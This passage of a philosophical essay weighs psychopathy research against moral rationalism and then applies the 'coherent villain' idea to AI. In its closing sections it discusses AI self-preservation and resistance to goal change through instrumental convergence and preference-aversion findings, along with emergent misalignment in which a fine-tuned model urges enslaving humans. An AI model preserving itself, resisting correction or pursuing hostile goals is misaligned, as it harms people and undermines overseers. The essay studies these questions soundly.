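Newer research tries to separate these possibilities. In the standard dilemmas, causing harm always saves more people and always breaks a moral rule, so researchers cannot tell which a participant is responding to. The CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model uses several versions of each dilemma, including some where acting does more harm than good and some where a moral rule requires the participant to act. By comparing the answers, researchers can estimate how much a participant responds to consequences and to moral rules, and how much he prefers to do nothing.

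The 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology* finds that people with strong psychopathic traits respond less to moral rules, a result it calls very robust. In several studies they also responded less to consequences and had a weaker preference for inaction. Other studies, including one of Chinese students, did not find the weaker response to consequences. So psychopathic traits don't seem to make people more concerned with saving lives. Many of the participants were students or paid online volunteers, so the results may not apply to offenders.

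*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) is the main summary of the older research. It is a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results from 27 samples, with 4,376 participants in total. Some had answered trolley dilemmas. Others had taken tests based on the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied the reasons people give for their moral choices. In his most famous story, a man wonders whether to steal a drug that could save his wife's life. Test-takers who cite the risk of prison score lower than those who appeal to the value of human life, whether or not they think he should steal the drug.

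A separate analysis covered six studies that used questionnaires to measure how much various moral concerns matter to people. The results are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Unusual moral judgement, dilemmas and Kohlberg tests together | .14 |
| Dilemmas only | .16 |
| Kohlberg tests only | .10 (not significant) |
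| Concern about harm | −.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −.17 |
| Concern about purity | −.15 |
| Concern about authority | −.14 |
| Concern about loyalty | −.07 (not significant) |

A correlation of .14 is small. Of two participants picked at random, the one with more psychopathic traits would give the more unusual moral judgements about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Even a correlation of .14 may be too high, because the average was .18 in published studies and only .03 in unpublished ones, although this difference was not quite significant. Marshall and colleagues also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as unusual, so a convinced utilitarian would have raised the figure.

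The individual results ranged from −.41 in one group of offenders to .67 in a group of 24 men from the general public. Most of the samples were students or members of the public. The meta-analysis did not include the moral/conventional task, so it cannot settle whether Blair was right about that.

Perhaps the total score hides differences between the facets. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 study of criminal offenders, found no meaningful relation between total scores and moral decisions, but individual facets were related to different decisions. The evidence on callousness is confusing. Callous offenders did worse at the forced-choice sorting, but Marshall and colleagues describe an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders in which the most callous men appealed to advanced moral reasons *more* often than the others.

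Some researchers doubt the popular picture of the psychopath. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020), in *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) psychopaths dangerous, untreatable, and without conscience?*, reviewed the research on Hare's checklist and found little support for any of the three beliefs in their title. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Revisiting ‘The Psychopath Test’* explains that this matters outside the laboratory because the diagnosis can affect an offender's treatment and sentence.

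Their doubts about danger may be too strong. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, which combined earlier meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people, found a correlation of .28 between psychopathy and measures such as reoffending and aggression, about twice psychopathy's correlation with unusual moral judgement. But part of the link with reoffending and aggression may arise because the checklist gives points for past crimes, which also predict future crimes.

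### Knowing and caring

Most of these tests show only whether someone can give the usual answer. A man may know that robbery is wrong, just as he knows that Paris is the capital of France, without this making him any more reluctant to rob someone. It would then be more accurate to say that he "doesn't care", but that claim needs separate evidence. The checklist can't provide it, because assessors give points for callousness and lack of remorse, so high scorers lack remorse partly by definition.

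Some studies have tried to separate the two. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered ten moral dilemmas and said whether the harmful act in each was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. We would expect this pattern if they shared other people's moral judgements but gave them less weight. It is also a reason to be careful with Cima's results, since she asked only whether people would do the act.

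Everyday wrongs are more realistic test cases than trolley problems. In the second study of *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, 32 people judged how wrong it would be to harm others in various everyday ways, and their judgements were not significantly related to their psychopathic traits. But the group was small and did not consist of convicted psychopaths, so this is only weak evidence that psychopaths' moral judgement is intact.

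Questionnaires on moral concerns suggest that psychopathic people care less about harm. Gay, Vitacco and colleagues (2018), in *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions*, found this among both students and other adults, but found no deficit in their moral judgement. The link with harm may also be circular, because someone who agrees on one questionnaire that other people's feelings don't matter to him is unlikely to say on the next that preventing suffering is his highest concern.

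Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) reduced this problem in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* by using clinical assessments of psychopathy for 222 male offenders and relying on self-report only for the men's moral concerns. Men with higher psychopathy scores cared less about preventing harm and about fairness, but their concern for authority, loyalty and purity was normal or nearly normal. If they had been trying to impress the researchers, they would probably have claimed to care about harm as well.

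This difference may also affect moral judgement in ways that trolley dilemmas miss. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that these dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked separately about physical harm and emotional distress, they found that psychopathic traits did affect judgements about frightening people. So someone might give the usual answer about killing one person to save five and still see little wrong with terrifying a shopkeeper.

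Researchers disagree about the emotions that are supposed to explain these findings. In the Dutch study, a stressful task raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other offenders and in the men with no record, but not significantly in the psychopaths. But Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, note that studies of psychopaths' emotional reactions have been inconsistent, and ask whether this is because some use clinical assessments and others questionnaires. *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* reviewed 66 studies of empathy in people assessed with Hare's checklists, but the studies reported their results too differently for a useful meta-analysis.

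Most psychopaths probably know which acts other people consider morally wrong, and can usually tell them from broken conventions. Whether they grasp why hurting someone is wrong is less certain, since Blair's men seldom mentioned the victim and callous offenders were worse at telling the two kinds of act apart. There is better evidence that psychopaths care less about harm, but the difference is one of degree. With a correlation of −.26, the more psychopathic of two people would be more concerned about harm about 42 times in 100. A high score on the checklist is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular man cares about his victims, and none of these studies has identified anyone like Caligula.

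## Does the evidence on psychopaths count against moral rationalism?

Moral rationalists think that morality comes from reason. Psychopaths seem to be a problem for them because many people believe that psychopaths think clearly and lack only feeling, and psychopaths, unlike the coherent Caligula, are real. But philosophers have used "moral rationalism" for three separate claims, and a fact about psychopaths may count against one without affecting the others.

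- *The causal claim*: people arrive at their moral judgements by reasoning.
- *The normative claim*: moral requirements are requirements of reason, so anyone who ignores them is to that extent irrational.
- *The motivational claim*: a rational person who judges that an act is wrong is at least somewhat moved not to do it.

To refute the causal claim, a psychologist would need to find people who reason normally but make abnormal moral judgements because their emotions are abnormal. To refute the motivational claim, she would need to find a rational person who sincerely judges that robbery is wrong but isn't at all reluctant to rob. The same psychopath can't easily be a counterexample to both claims, because his judgement about robbery would have to be abnormal to refute the first and normal to refute the second.

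Caligula is a counterexample to the normative claim. Experiments bear on that claim least, because it concerns what reason requires rather than what people do. Similarly, people's mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. Even if a psychologist found someone who met every agreed standard of good reasoning and still saw no reason to be moral, a Kantian could reply that this person fails a further standard.

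In *Michael Smith, Rationalism, And The Moral Psychology Of Psychopathy*, Zarpentine divides the normative claim into a conceptual part, that moral requirements are by definition requirements of reason, and a substantive part, that such requirements exist. Anyone who accepts the conceptual part but rejects the substantive part has to conclude that nothing is morally required. Zarpentine thinks that if psychopaths give us grounds to reject the substantive part, we should consider dropping the conceptual part too, to preserve morality.

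### Nichols's argument from missing emotion

The American philosopher Shaun Nichols made the best-known case against rationalism in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002). He started from Blair's finding that psychopaths failed to distinguish moral wrongs from broken conventions. Nichols concluded that psychopaths reason well enough but lack a normal emotional response to suffering, so emotion rather than reason explains ordinary moral judgement, a view philosophers call sentimentalism. He gave two reasons for rejecting the explanation a rationalist might offer, that psychopaths can't see things from other people's point of view. Psychopaths are often good at working out what people think, which they need to do to con them. Autistic children often find this difficult, yet Blair reported in 1996 that they do distinguish moral wrongs such as hitting from broken conventions such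 as talking in class.

Blair's finding, from only ten men, is now the weakest part of the argument, since later studies found little unusual in psychopaths' moral judgements. Sackris says that experiments have largely failed to confirm that psychopaths can't make moral judgements. If they judge much as other people do, there is little difference for their lack of emotion to explain. But they may have learned the usual verdicts from people whose emotions produced them, so their judgements don't show how well people can make moral judgements without normal emotions, as a rationalist might claim.

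Nichols also argued against the motivational claim. He described a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and most respondents said that the man understood that it was wrong. This suggests that ordinary people don't think a moral judgement must come with a motive. But the motivational claim covers only rational people, and the respondents didn't say whether the criminal was rational. A rationalist can also suspect that the man uses "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong.

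According to a discussion of his work published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Nichols addressed the normative claim by imagining Martians who are rational but don't share our moral norms because their emotions differ from ours. We would be appalled by them, but Nichols thinks we have no independent basis for calling our emotions right and theirs wrong, so he concludes that they make no intellectual mistake. Research on psychopaths supports at most his premise that moral norms depend on emotions. A Kantian could accept that premise as a claim about psychology and still say that the Martians are making a mistake, just as she says that Caligula is.

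### Kennett on duty without easy empathy

In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett uses a comparison with autism to argue that the core moral motive is reverence for reason or duty, as Kant thought, and that the psychopath lacks this. People commonly explain the psychopath's amoralism by his lack of empathy. Kennett points out that researchers also describe a lack of empathy as a critical impairment in autism, yet it isn't clear that autistic people are amoral. For example, an autistic accountant might be unable to tell from a colleague's face that he is upset, but be troubled when he explains that she has broken a promise to him, because she thinks that promises matter and that the rules apply to her too.

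The comparison is less clear than it looks, because "empathy" can mean working out what someone feels or being moved by it. Autistic people may find it difficult to work out what someone feels, but many are distressed once they learn that someone is suffering. Psychopaths tend to recognize what others feel without being moved by it. The accountant may therefore care about the promise because she cares about her colleague, as a sentimentalist would expect.

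MIT OpenCourseWare's *Autism and Sociopathy*, a set of lecture notes, gives two other ways to explain the contrast. Perhaps autistic people and sociopaths understand morality equally well and differ only in motivation. In that case, sociopaths threaten the motivational claim unless they are irrational. Or perhaps only autistic people understand how moral obligations differ from conventional ones. Sociopaths would then not threaten the motivational claim, because they wouldn't be making moral judgements.

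Even if Kennett is right about what moves the accountant, it doesn't follow that reason requires everyone to revere duty. Street could say that the accountant happens to value duty and the psychopath doesn't. In *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, Kennett (2006) defends the more modest conclusion that rationalist accounts of moral judgement are compatible with the evidence on psychopaths.

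### Maibom on psychopaths who defeat their own purposes

Robert Hare, who designed the checklist, once described an offender who decided to buy some beer on his way to a party but had left his wallet at home, a few streets away. An intelligent egoist would have gone back for it, but this man picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed a petrol station to save himself the walk, badly injuring the attendant.

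Cases like this suggest that psychopaths don't reason as well as Nichols assumes. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that their practical reason is impaired, and that rationalists can therefore explain their moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. She relies on Kant's principle that whoever wills an end also wills the means that are indispensable to it and in his power. Jurjako and Malatesti (2016), in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy*, describe the main experiments in which psychopaths do worse than other people:

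- *Learning from punishment*: David Lykken (1957) built a "mental maze" with 20 decision points, each with four levers. One lever let the participant advance, and one of the three wrong levers gave him an electric shock. Psychopaths were slower to learn to avoid the shocks.
- *Knowing when to stop*: a player starts with ten chips and may draw up to 100 cards. An ace or picture card wins a chip and a number card loses one. The chance of losing rises by ten percentage points with every ten cards, until winning is impossible. A player who stops after 40 cards will have about 30 chips, while one who plays all 100 will have none. Psychopaths go on playing for longer.
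- *Reversal learning*: the player learns by trial and error which of two shapes the computer counts as correct, and the computer then switches them. Psychopaths make more mistakes after the switch.
- *Gambling*: ten cards from either of two tempting decks win $1,000 but lose $1,250. Ten cards from either of two duller decks win $500 and lose only $250. Psychopaths choose more riskily and lose more money.

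Maibom takes the results on punishment and gambling to show that psychopaths fail to will the means to their ends. But the results show this only if avoiding the shocks or keeping the chips mattered most to the people tested. A man who keeps getting shocks may not mind them much, and a man who goes on drawing cards may prefer playing to keeping his chips.

### Do they ignore the losses or fail to notice them?

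Jurjako and Malatesti accept the results but deny that they show irrationality. They focus on Kant's condition that the means must be in the agent's power. Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin isn't irrational to drink it. Likewise, a colour-blind player who can't see a red square against a green background may be slow to learn that the square now wins, but his reasoning isn't defective.

Two leading theories suggest that psychopaths are in a similar position. On Joseph Newman's theory, psychopaths concentrate on what they are doing and don't shift their attention to signs that the game has changed. On Blair's, the losing choices don't feel bad to them. On either theory, a psychopath would lack the information he needs rather than disregard it.

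Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Psychopaths do as well as anyone else at the card game if they can see their net winnings and have to pause before each choice. They are better than other people at ignoring distracting letters on a screen when a cue shows them in advance where to look.

Maibom could reply that if psychopaths can use the information when someone points it out, they could have used it before. Jurjako and Malatesti answer that the easier versions of these tests rely on different mental mechanisms, so passing them doesn't show what a psychopath could have done in the original test. This seems right if the question is whether he violates Kant's principle. But we normally expect a good practical reasoner to look out for signs that his plan is failing. A man who keeps missing them may be bad at practical reasoning even if he always takes the means he knows about.

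Some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes fail in a way that fits Maibom's description better. When the correct answer changed in one reversal test, they said things like "they've switched!" but kept choosing the old one. Some tried to instruct themselves to choose correctly, but it didn't work. These patients seem to know the means to their end but fail to take it. Jurjako and Malatesti suggest asking psychopaths to describe what they notice during the tests, to find out whether they also notice the change but fail to act on it.

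The tests also cover only a small part of practical reason. Maibom lists five requirements, including that a person's specific intentions should be consistent with one another. Jurjako and Malatesti note that the learning tests weren't designed to measure this kind of consistency, which matters more to a Kantian than doing well in a card game.

### Planning, self-control and callousness

Researchers have also tested psychopaths' executive functions, the mental skills people use to plan, restrain themselves, switch between tasks and keep information in mind. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart et al., 2024) combines 50 studies, with 5,694 participants in total, and excludes tests that involve rewards or punishments. The table gives the results in standard deviations, where negative numbers mean worse performance.

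| Skill | Psychopathy overall | Interpersonal and affective traits | Lifestyle and antisocial traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All skills together | −0.23 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.25 |
| Stopping oneself | −0.20 | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Planning | −0.50 | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.44 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.15 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Working memory | −0.13 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.24 |

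The overall difference of −0.23 is small. A psychopathic person would still do better than a non-psychopathic one about 44 times in 100. For planning, the figure would be about 36 in 100, but Burghart and colleagues found signs of publication bias and think the real difference is probably smaller. They conclude that poor executive function is not a key feature of psychopathy.

The problems seem to be associated mainly with impulsive and antisocial traits, and much less with interpersonal and affective traits such as charm and callousness. This contrast was less clear in the analysis limited to Hare's checklist and similar measures, where interpersonal and affective traits were also associated with worse planning (−0.39), though that figure comes from just three studies.

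Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast among 811 men in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*. Men with stronger interpersonal traits, such as glibness and manipulativeness, were better at producing words quickly, explaining proverbs and suppressing automatic responses. Men with stronger antisocial traits were worse at explaining proverbs and suppressing responses. No trait reliably predicted performance on a planning puzzle. The four facets of the checklist, together with age, explained less than 7 per cent of the variation on any test. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* reports that, among 214 men, those with a more impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle spent less time thinking before starting a planning task.

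These results are a problem for Maibom's reply. The rationalist needs to identify a defect of reason that explains why psychopaths don't care about their victims, not just why they end up in prison. Impulsiveness may explain why Hare's offender robbed the petrol station, but it doesn't explain a lack of remorse afterwards. Many impulsive people gamble away their wages and are sorry for what they have done to their families.

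Difficulty learning from punishment looks more promising, because it may be connected with callousness. *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* reports that callous traits are associated mainly with difficulty learning from punishments and losses, not from rewards. But Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, found no difference in overall learning performance between students with stronger and weaker psychopathic traits, although one measure of learning speed differed when they stood to lose. And if Blair is right about why psychopaths learn badly, the underlying problem is emotional, as Nichols would expect.

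Economic games can't settle whether psychopaths reason badly either. *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a set of meta-analyses, found that more psychopathic people were less inclined to cooperate. But in many such games, a selfish player earns more by not cooperating when others do.

Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks rationalists should say that feelings are involved in responding to reasons, rather than keep trying to show that psychopaths' bad behaviour is mainly due to poor reasoning. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that people make good decisions partly because emotions mark some options as bad. On this view, a psychopath who feels nothing at a victim's pain responds badly to his reasons for helping, just as a gambler who feels nothing when he loses responds badly to his reasons for stopping.

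This defence is better than Maibom's because it applies even to a psychopath who plans well. But the gambler's reason to stop comes from his desire to keep his money. To treat the psychopath in the same way, Coates needs to show that the victim's pain is a reason for the psychopath whatever he wants, and the psychology of emotion can't establish that.

### Psychopaths compared with Caligula

Many psychopaths have trouble sticking to any end, whereas Caligula is devoted to one. He lets the popular senator go, and he would also have walked home for his wallet. Men who score highly on Hare's checklist often do so partly because they are impulsive and have no realistic plans. Wonderly adds in *Psychopathy, agency, and practical reason* that real psychopaths are not especially sadistic and are rarely committed to doing evil for its own sake.

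Most diagnosed psychopaths are therefore poor real-life examples of coherent villains. If someone cites a psychopath as proof that a rational person can ignore morality, a Kantian can fairly ask for evidence that the psychopath is rational even about his own interests. But she can't assume that he isn't, since Jurjako and Malatesti argue in a later paper on criminal responsibility that the data don't show general rational incapacities across different contexts.

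But the Kantian claims that *every* villain makes a mistake in being a villain, so a psychopath who plans badly is not enough to support her. Hare's offender could learn to plan ahead without caring any more about petrol station attendants, and he would then be more like Caligula. His impulsiveness gives no reason to think that a careful, coherent villain is impossible.

The way researchers find psychopaths also makes careful ones hard to study. Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman estimated in 2011 that about 93 per cent of adult male psychopaths in the United States were in prison or jail, or on parole or probation. Since the checklist gives points for past crimes, and researchers recruit many participants in prisons, they are likely to miss callous men who stay out of trouble. Even if every psychopath they studied were careless, that wouldn't show that a psychopath couldn't be careful.

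Sharon Ishikawa, Adrian Raine and colleagues (2001) looked for psychopaths outside prison and found 13 who had committed crimes but had never been convicted. These men did better on a test of executive function than both convicted psychopaths and a comparison group. Thirteen men are too few to tell us much about psychopaths in general, but the result suggests that psychopaths can be good at planning.

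Korsgaard's normative claim is that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing other people's humanity, and none of these experiments tests whether that is true. She doesn't claim that villains fail to get what they want, so Kantians would not have to give up the normative claim even if psychologists found a callous man who was excellent at getting what he wanted.

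## What do consistent villains show about an AI with hostile goals?

Psychologists have not found a real person like the coherent Caligula, but some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that engineers could build a machine like him. It would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and nothing in those goals would count against harming people. The dispute over whether such a machine is possible repeats much of the dispute between Kantians and Humeans.

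### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the central claim the orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine far cleverer than any human might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach or making paperclips. The thesis includes "almost" because there are a few exceptions. For example, a mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

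Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. His example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this man was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because he needs only the claim that the man could still be highly intelligent.

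Bostrom's use of the example is fair, since neither Parfit nor Street denies that the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays can plan. But in the version Bostrom quotes, the man's indifference ends when Tuesday arrives. Caligula would have been a better example because he wants the same thing every day.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims less than Street does. She says that a coherent Caligula makes no mistake about his reasons. Bostrom's thesis could be true even if there were moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, because a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them. He also doesn't rely on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. Even if some beliefs can, a machine might never acquire them, or might have a desire strong enough to override them. It might also work so differently from us that it had nothing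 we could call beliefs or desires.

The philosopher David Chalmers explained in 2010 why this matters for an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A Humean would expect the resulting machines to have whatever values their makers happened to pass on. A Kantian who thought that intelligence brings rationality, and that rationality brings morality, could expect a "morality explosion" as well. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He also noted that Kant's kind of rationality may already have morality built into it, so it need not increase with intelligence. The same doubt arose about Bagnoli's account of reflection.

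### Indifference, not cruelty

The usual worry about AI is that it would be indifferent to people, not that it would love cruelty. Street's Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else, is therefore a better model of that danger than Caligula. She is harmless because she has little power. If she could reshape the planet, she might replace every city with grass, without wishing anybody ill.

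Bostrom supports this worry with a second thesis, *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources. De Maagt made a similar point about the means that every end requires, but Bostrom's argument needs only means that usually help. A machine whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would always benefit from more computers. People might get in its way, and their bodies and cities contain material it could use.

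A machine with a modest goal might still keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the machine would have no reason to stop unless checking had some drawback or it had something better to do.

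An AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi might treat people well as long as it needed them. Bostrom warns that its behaviour could change at once if it expected to compute more digits without us. Caligula's restraint towards the popular senator had the same weakness, since it depended on the guards.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way people use the thesis. They set out the standard argument as follows:

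1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true only if "intelligence" means something different in it. The first is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. A program that only plays chess, however well, threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the board and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But if it can think that widely, they ask, why would it never consider whether some things matter more than winning? Human beings reflect on their goals and sometimes change them.

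Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would rarely change that goal. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce, so it should nearly always keep its own. It would have reason to switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised a huge number of paperclips in return.

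Like Street's imaginary organisms with one value each, the machine has no other value to check its goal against. Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable goal of this kind, and a moral realist might deny that.

Caligula helps answer Müller and Cannon because his intelligence is general. He has considered other ways of living and knows what his victims feel, and he still prefers torture. So unless a Kantian can find a mistake in his reflection, being able to reflect on one's goals doesn't guarantee better ones. Müller and Cannon have shown that a machine might reconsider its goals, but we also need to know what it would compare them with.

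### Three claims about a hostile AI

People who cite consistent villains in discussions of AI may have any of these claims in mind:

- *Possibility*: a highly intelligent AI could have coherent goals that are hostile or indifferent to people.
- *No mistake*: such an AI need not be reasoning badly.
- *Likelihood*: developers will probably build one.

Caligula supports Possibility. His preferences are as consistent as the kindly physician's, and being good at planning does not favour the physician's. A human emperor would probably have affections that interfered with such preferences, but Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not have any of the concerns that evolution and social life give people. Bostrom claims only that such a mind is logically possible, however, and the same argument shows that a superintelligent machine could be kind.

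Suppose Kantians are right to deny No mistake, and one of them publishes a proof that every agent ought to respect humanity. The proof would not by itself make a machine behave well, because the machine might not understand it, or might understand it and behave as before. Korsgaard could then call the machine irrational, but that would not protect anyone.

Korsgaard's argument might not apply to an AI with hostile goals, because it is about agents who value things and take themselves to have reasons. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) says that any Kantian convergence would cover only rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and that a machine could be extremely effective without being such an agent.

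Häggström argues that for morality to restrain a superintelligent machine, there would have to be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover it, and anyone who discovered it would have to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even then we might not be safe, because if the true morality required only maximising pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace human beings with something that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

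A Kantian proof would still be worth having. If developers first managed to build a machine that changed its goals in response to good arguments, the proof would then give it a reason to change them for the better.

The thought experiment provides no evidence that an AI with hostile goals is likely. We can describe a coherent Caligula without learning how common such people are, and the same is true of machines. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that writers argue that hostile AI is possible and then proceed as if they had shown that it is likely. To find out how likely it is, we have to look at how developers train AI systems and what those systems do.

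### Do language models have consistent preferences?

The best-studied AI systems are large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then made each of 23 models choose which it would prefer from pairs of these descriptions.

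The larger models were more consistent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences. Random answers would produce them about 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are circular. The larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

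Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o implicitly valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences changed later, as Bostrom would predict, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that the models resist such changes. But larger models mostly disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Their preferences also became more alike, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text. So as the models became more consistent, they developed both good and bad preferences, but nothing like a love of torture.

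The test may make the models look more coherent than they are. The researchers sensibly presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, but this makes a model that always chose the first option appear indifferent between the two, not inconsistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models rarely have circular preferences, but it distinguishes this from ignoring economically irrelevant features of a choice. A model without circular preferences might still choose differently between gambles when their labels change.

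A more serious doubt is whether these preferences guide what the models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test this link rather than assume it. In earlier work it describes, models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Like Street's patient who saw no reason for her amputation, a model that ranks an outcome first but does nothing to bring it about may not really value it.

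### Malice from a narrow lesson

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues produced something closer to a villain by further training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave people computer code with security flaws and didn't warn them. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were of this kind, while the original model gave none. This effect, which they called "emergent misalignment", disappeared when the people in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. It seems to depend on the apparent bad intention and not on the code alone.

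Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, because a model may answer some questions badly and others well. They varied the training schedule for one narrow task but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The original model's internal activity as it read a question also helped predict how well it would answer that question after the harmful training, so the bad answers depend partly on what was already in the model.

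These experiments show that training can produce hostility that nobody asked for, which makes the worry about Likelihood more reasonable. But the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples, so the results don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Although the models sound more malicious than Ann, they are less coherent than Caligula. He hides his plans from the guards, whereas Betley's model was openly hostile in some answers and ordinary in most of the others.

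### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a "hot mess"?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail like coherent villains or like muddled people. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is C. A model that answers B every time has high bias, as we would expect if it were steadily pursuing a wrong goal, while a model that answers A, B and D at random has high variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. A model can therefore make fewer mistakes than another and still be more incoherent, if its mistakes are less predictable.

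Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but even on a single question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though their accuracy differed little.

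Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

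This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with what Mazeika and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A model can give consistent one-letter answers about which outcome it prefers and still behave inconsistently during a long programming task. Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in both studies.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. That is some evidence against expecting a mechanical Caligula. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that the training had not rewarded the models for anything seriously different from what the developers intended. When training does reward something seriously different, they worry that bias will come to dominate as models become more capable. People who worry about indifferent AI have this second case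 in mind, where a machine learns the wrong goal because its developers rewarded the wrong thing.

An agent can also be dangerous without being coherent. Bostrom notes that someone with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a bookmaker who exploits the inconsistency, but may lose very little if he never meets one. If the ancient writers are right, the historical Caligula was erratic, unlike the ideally coherent torturer named after him, and he still had a great many people killed.
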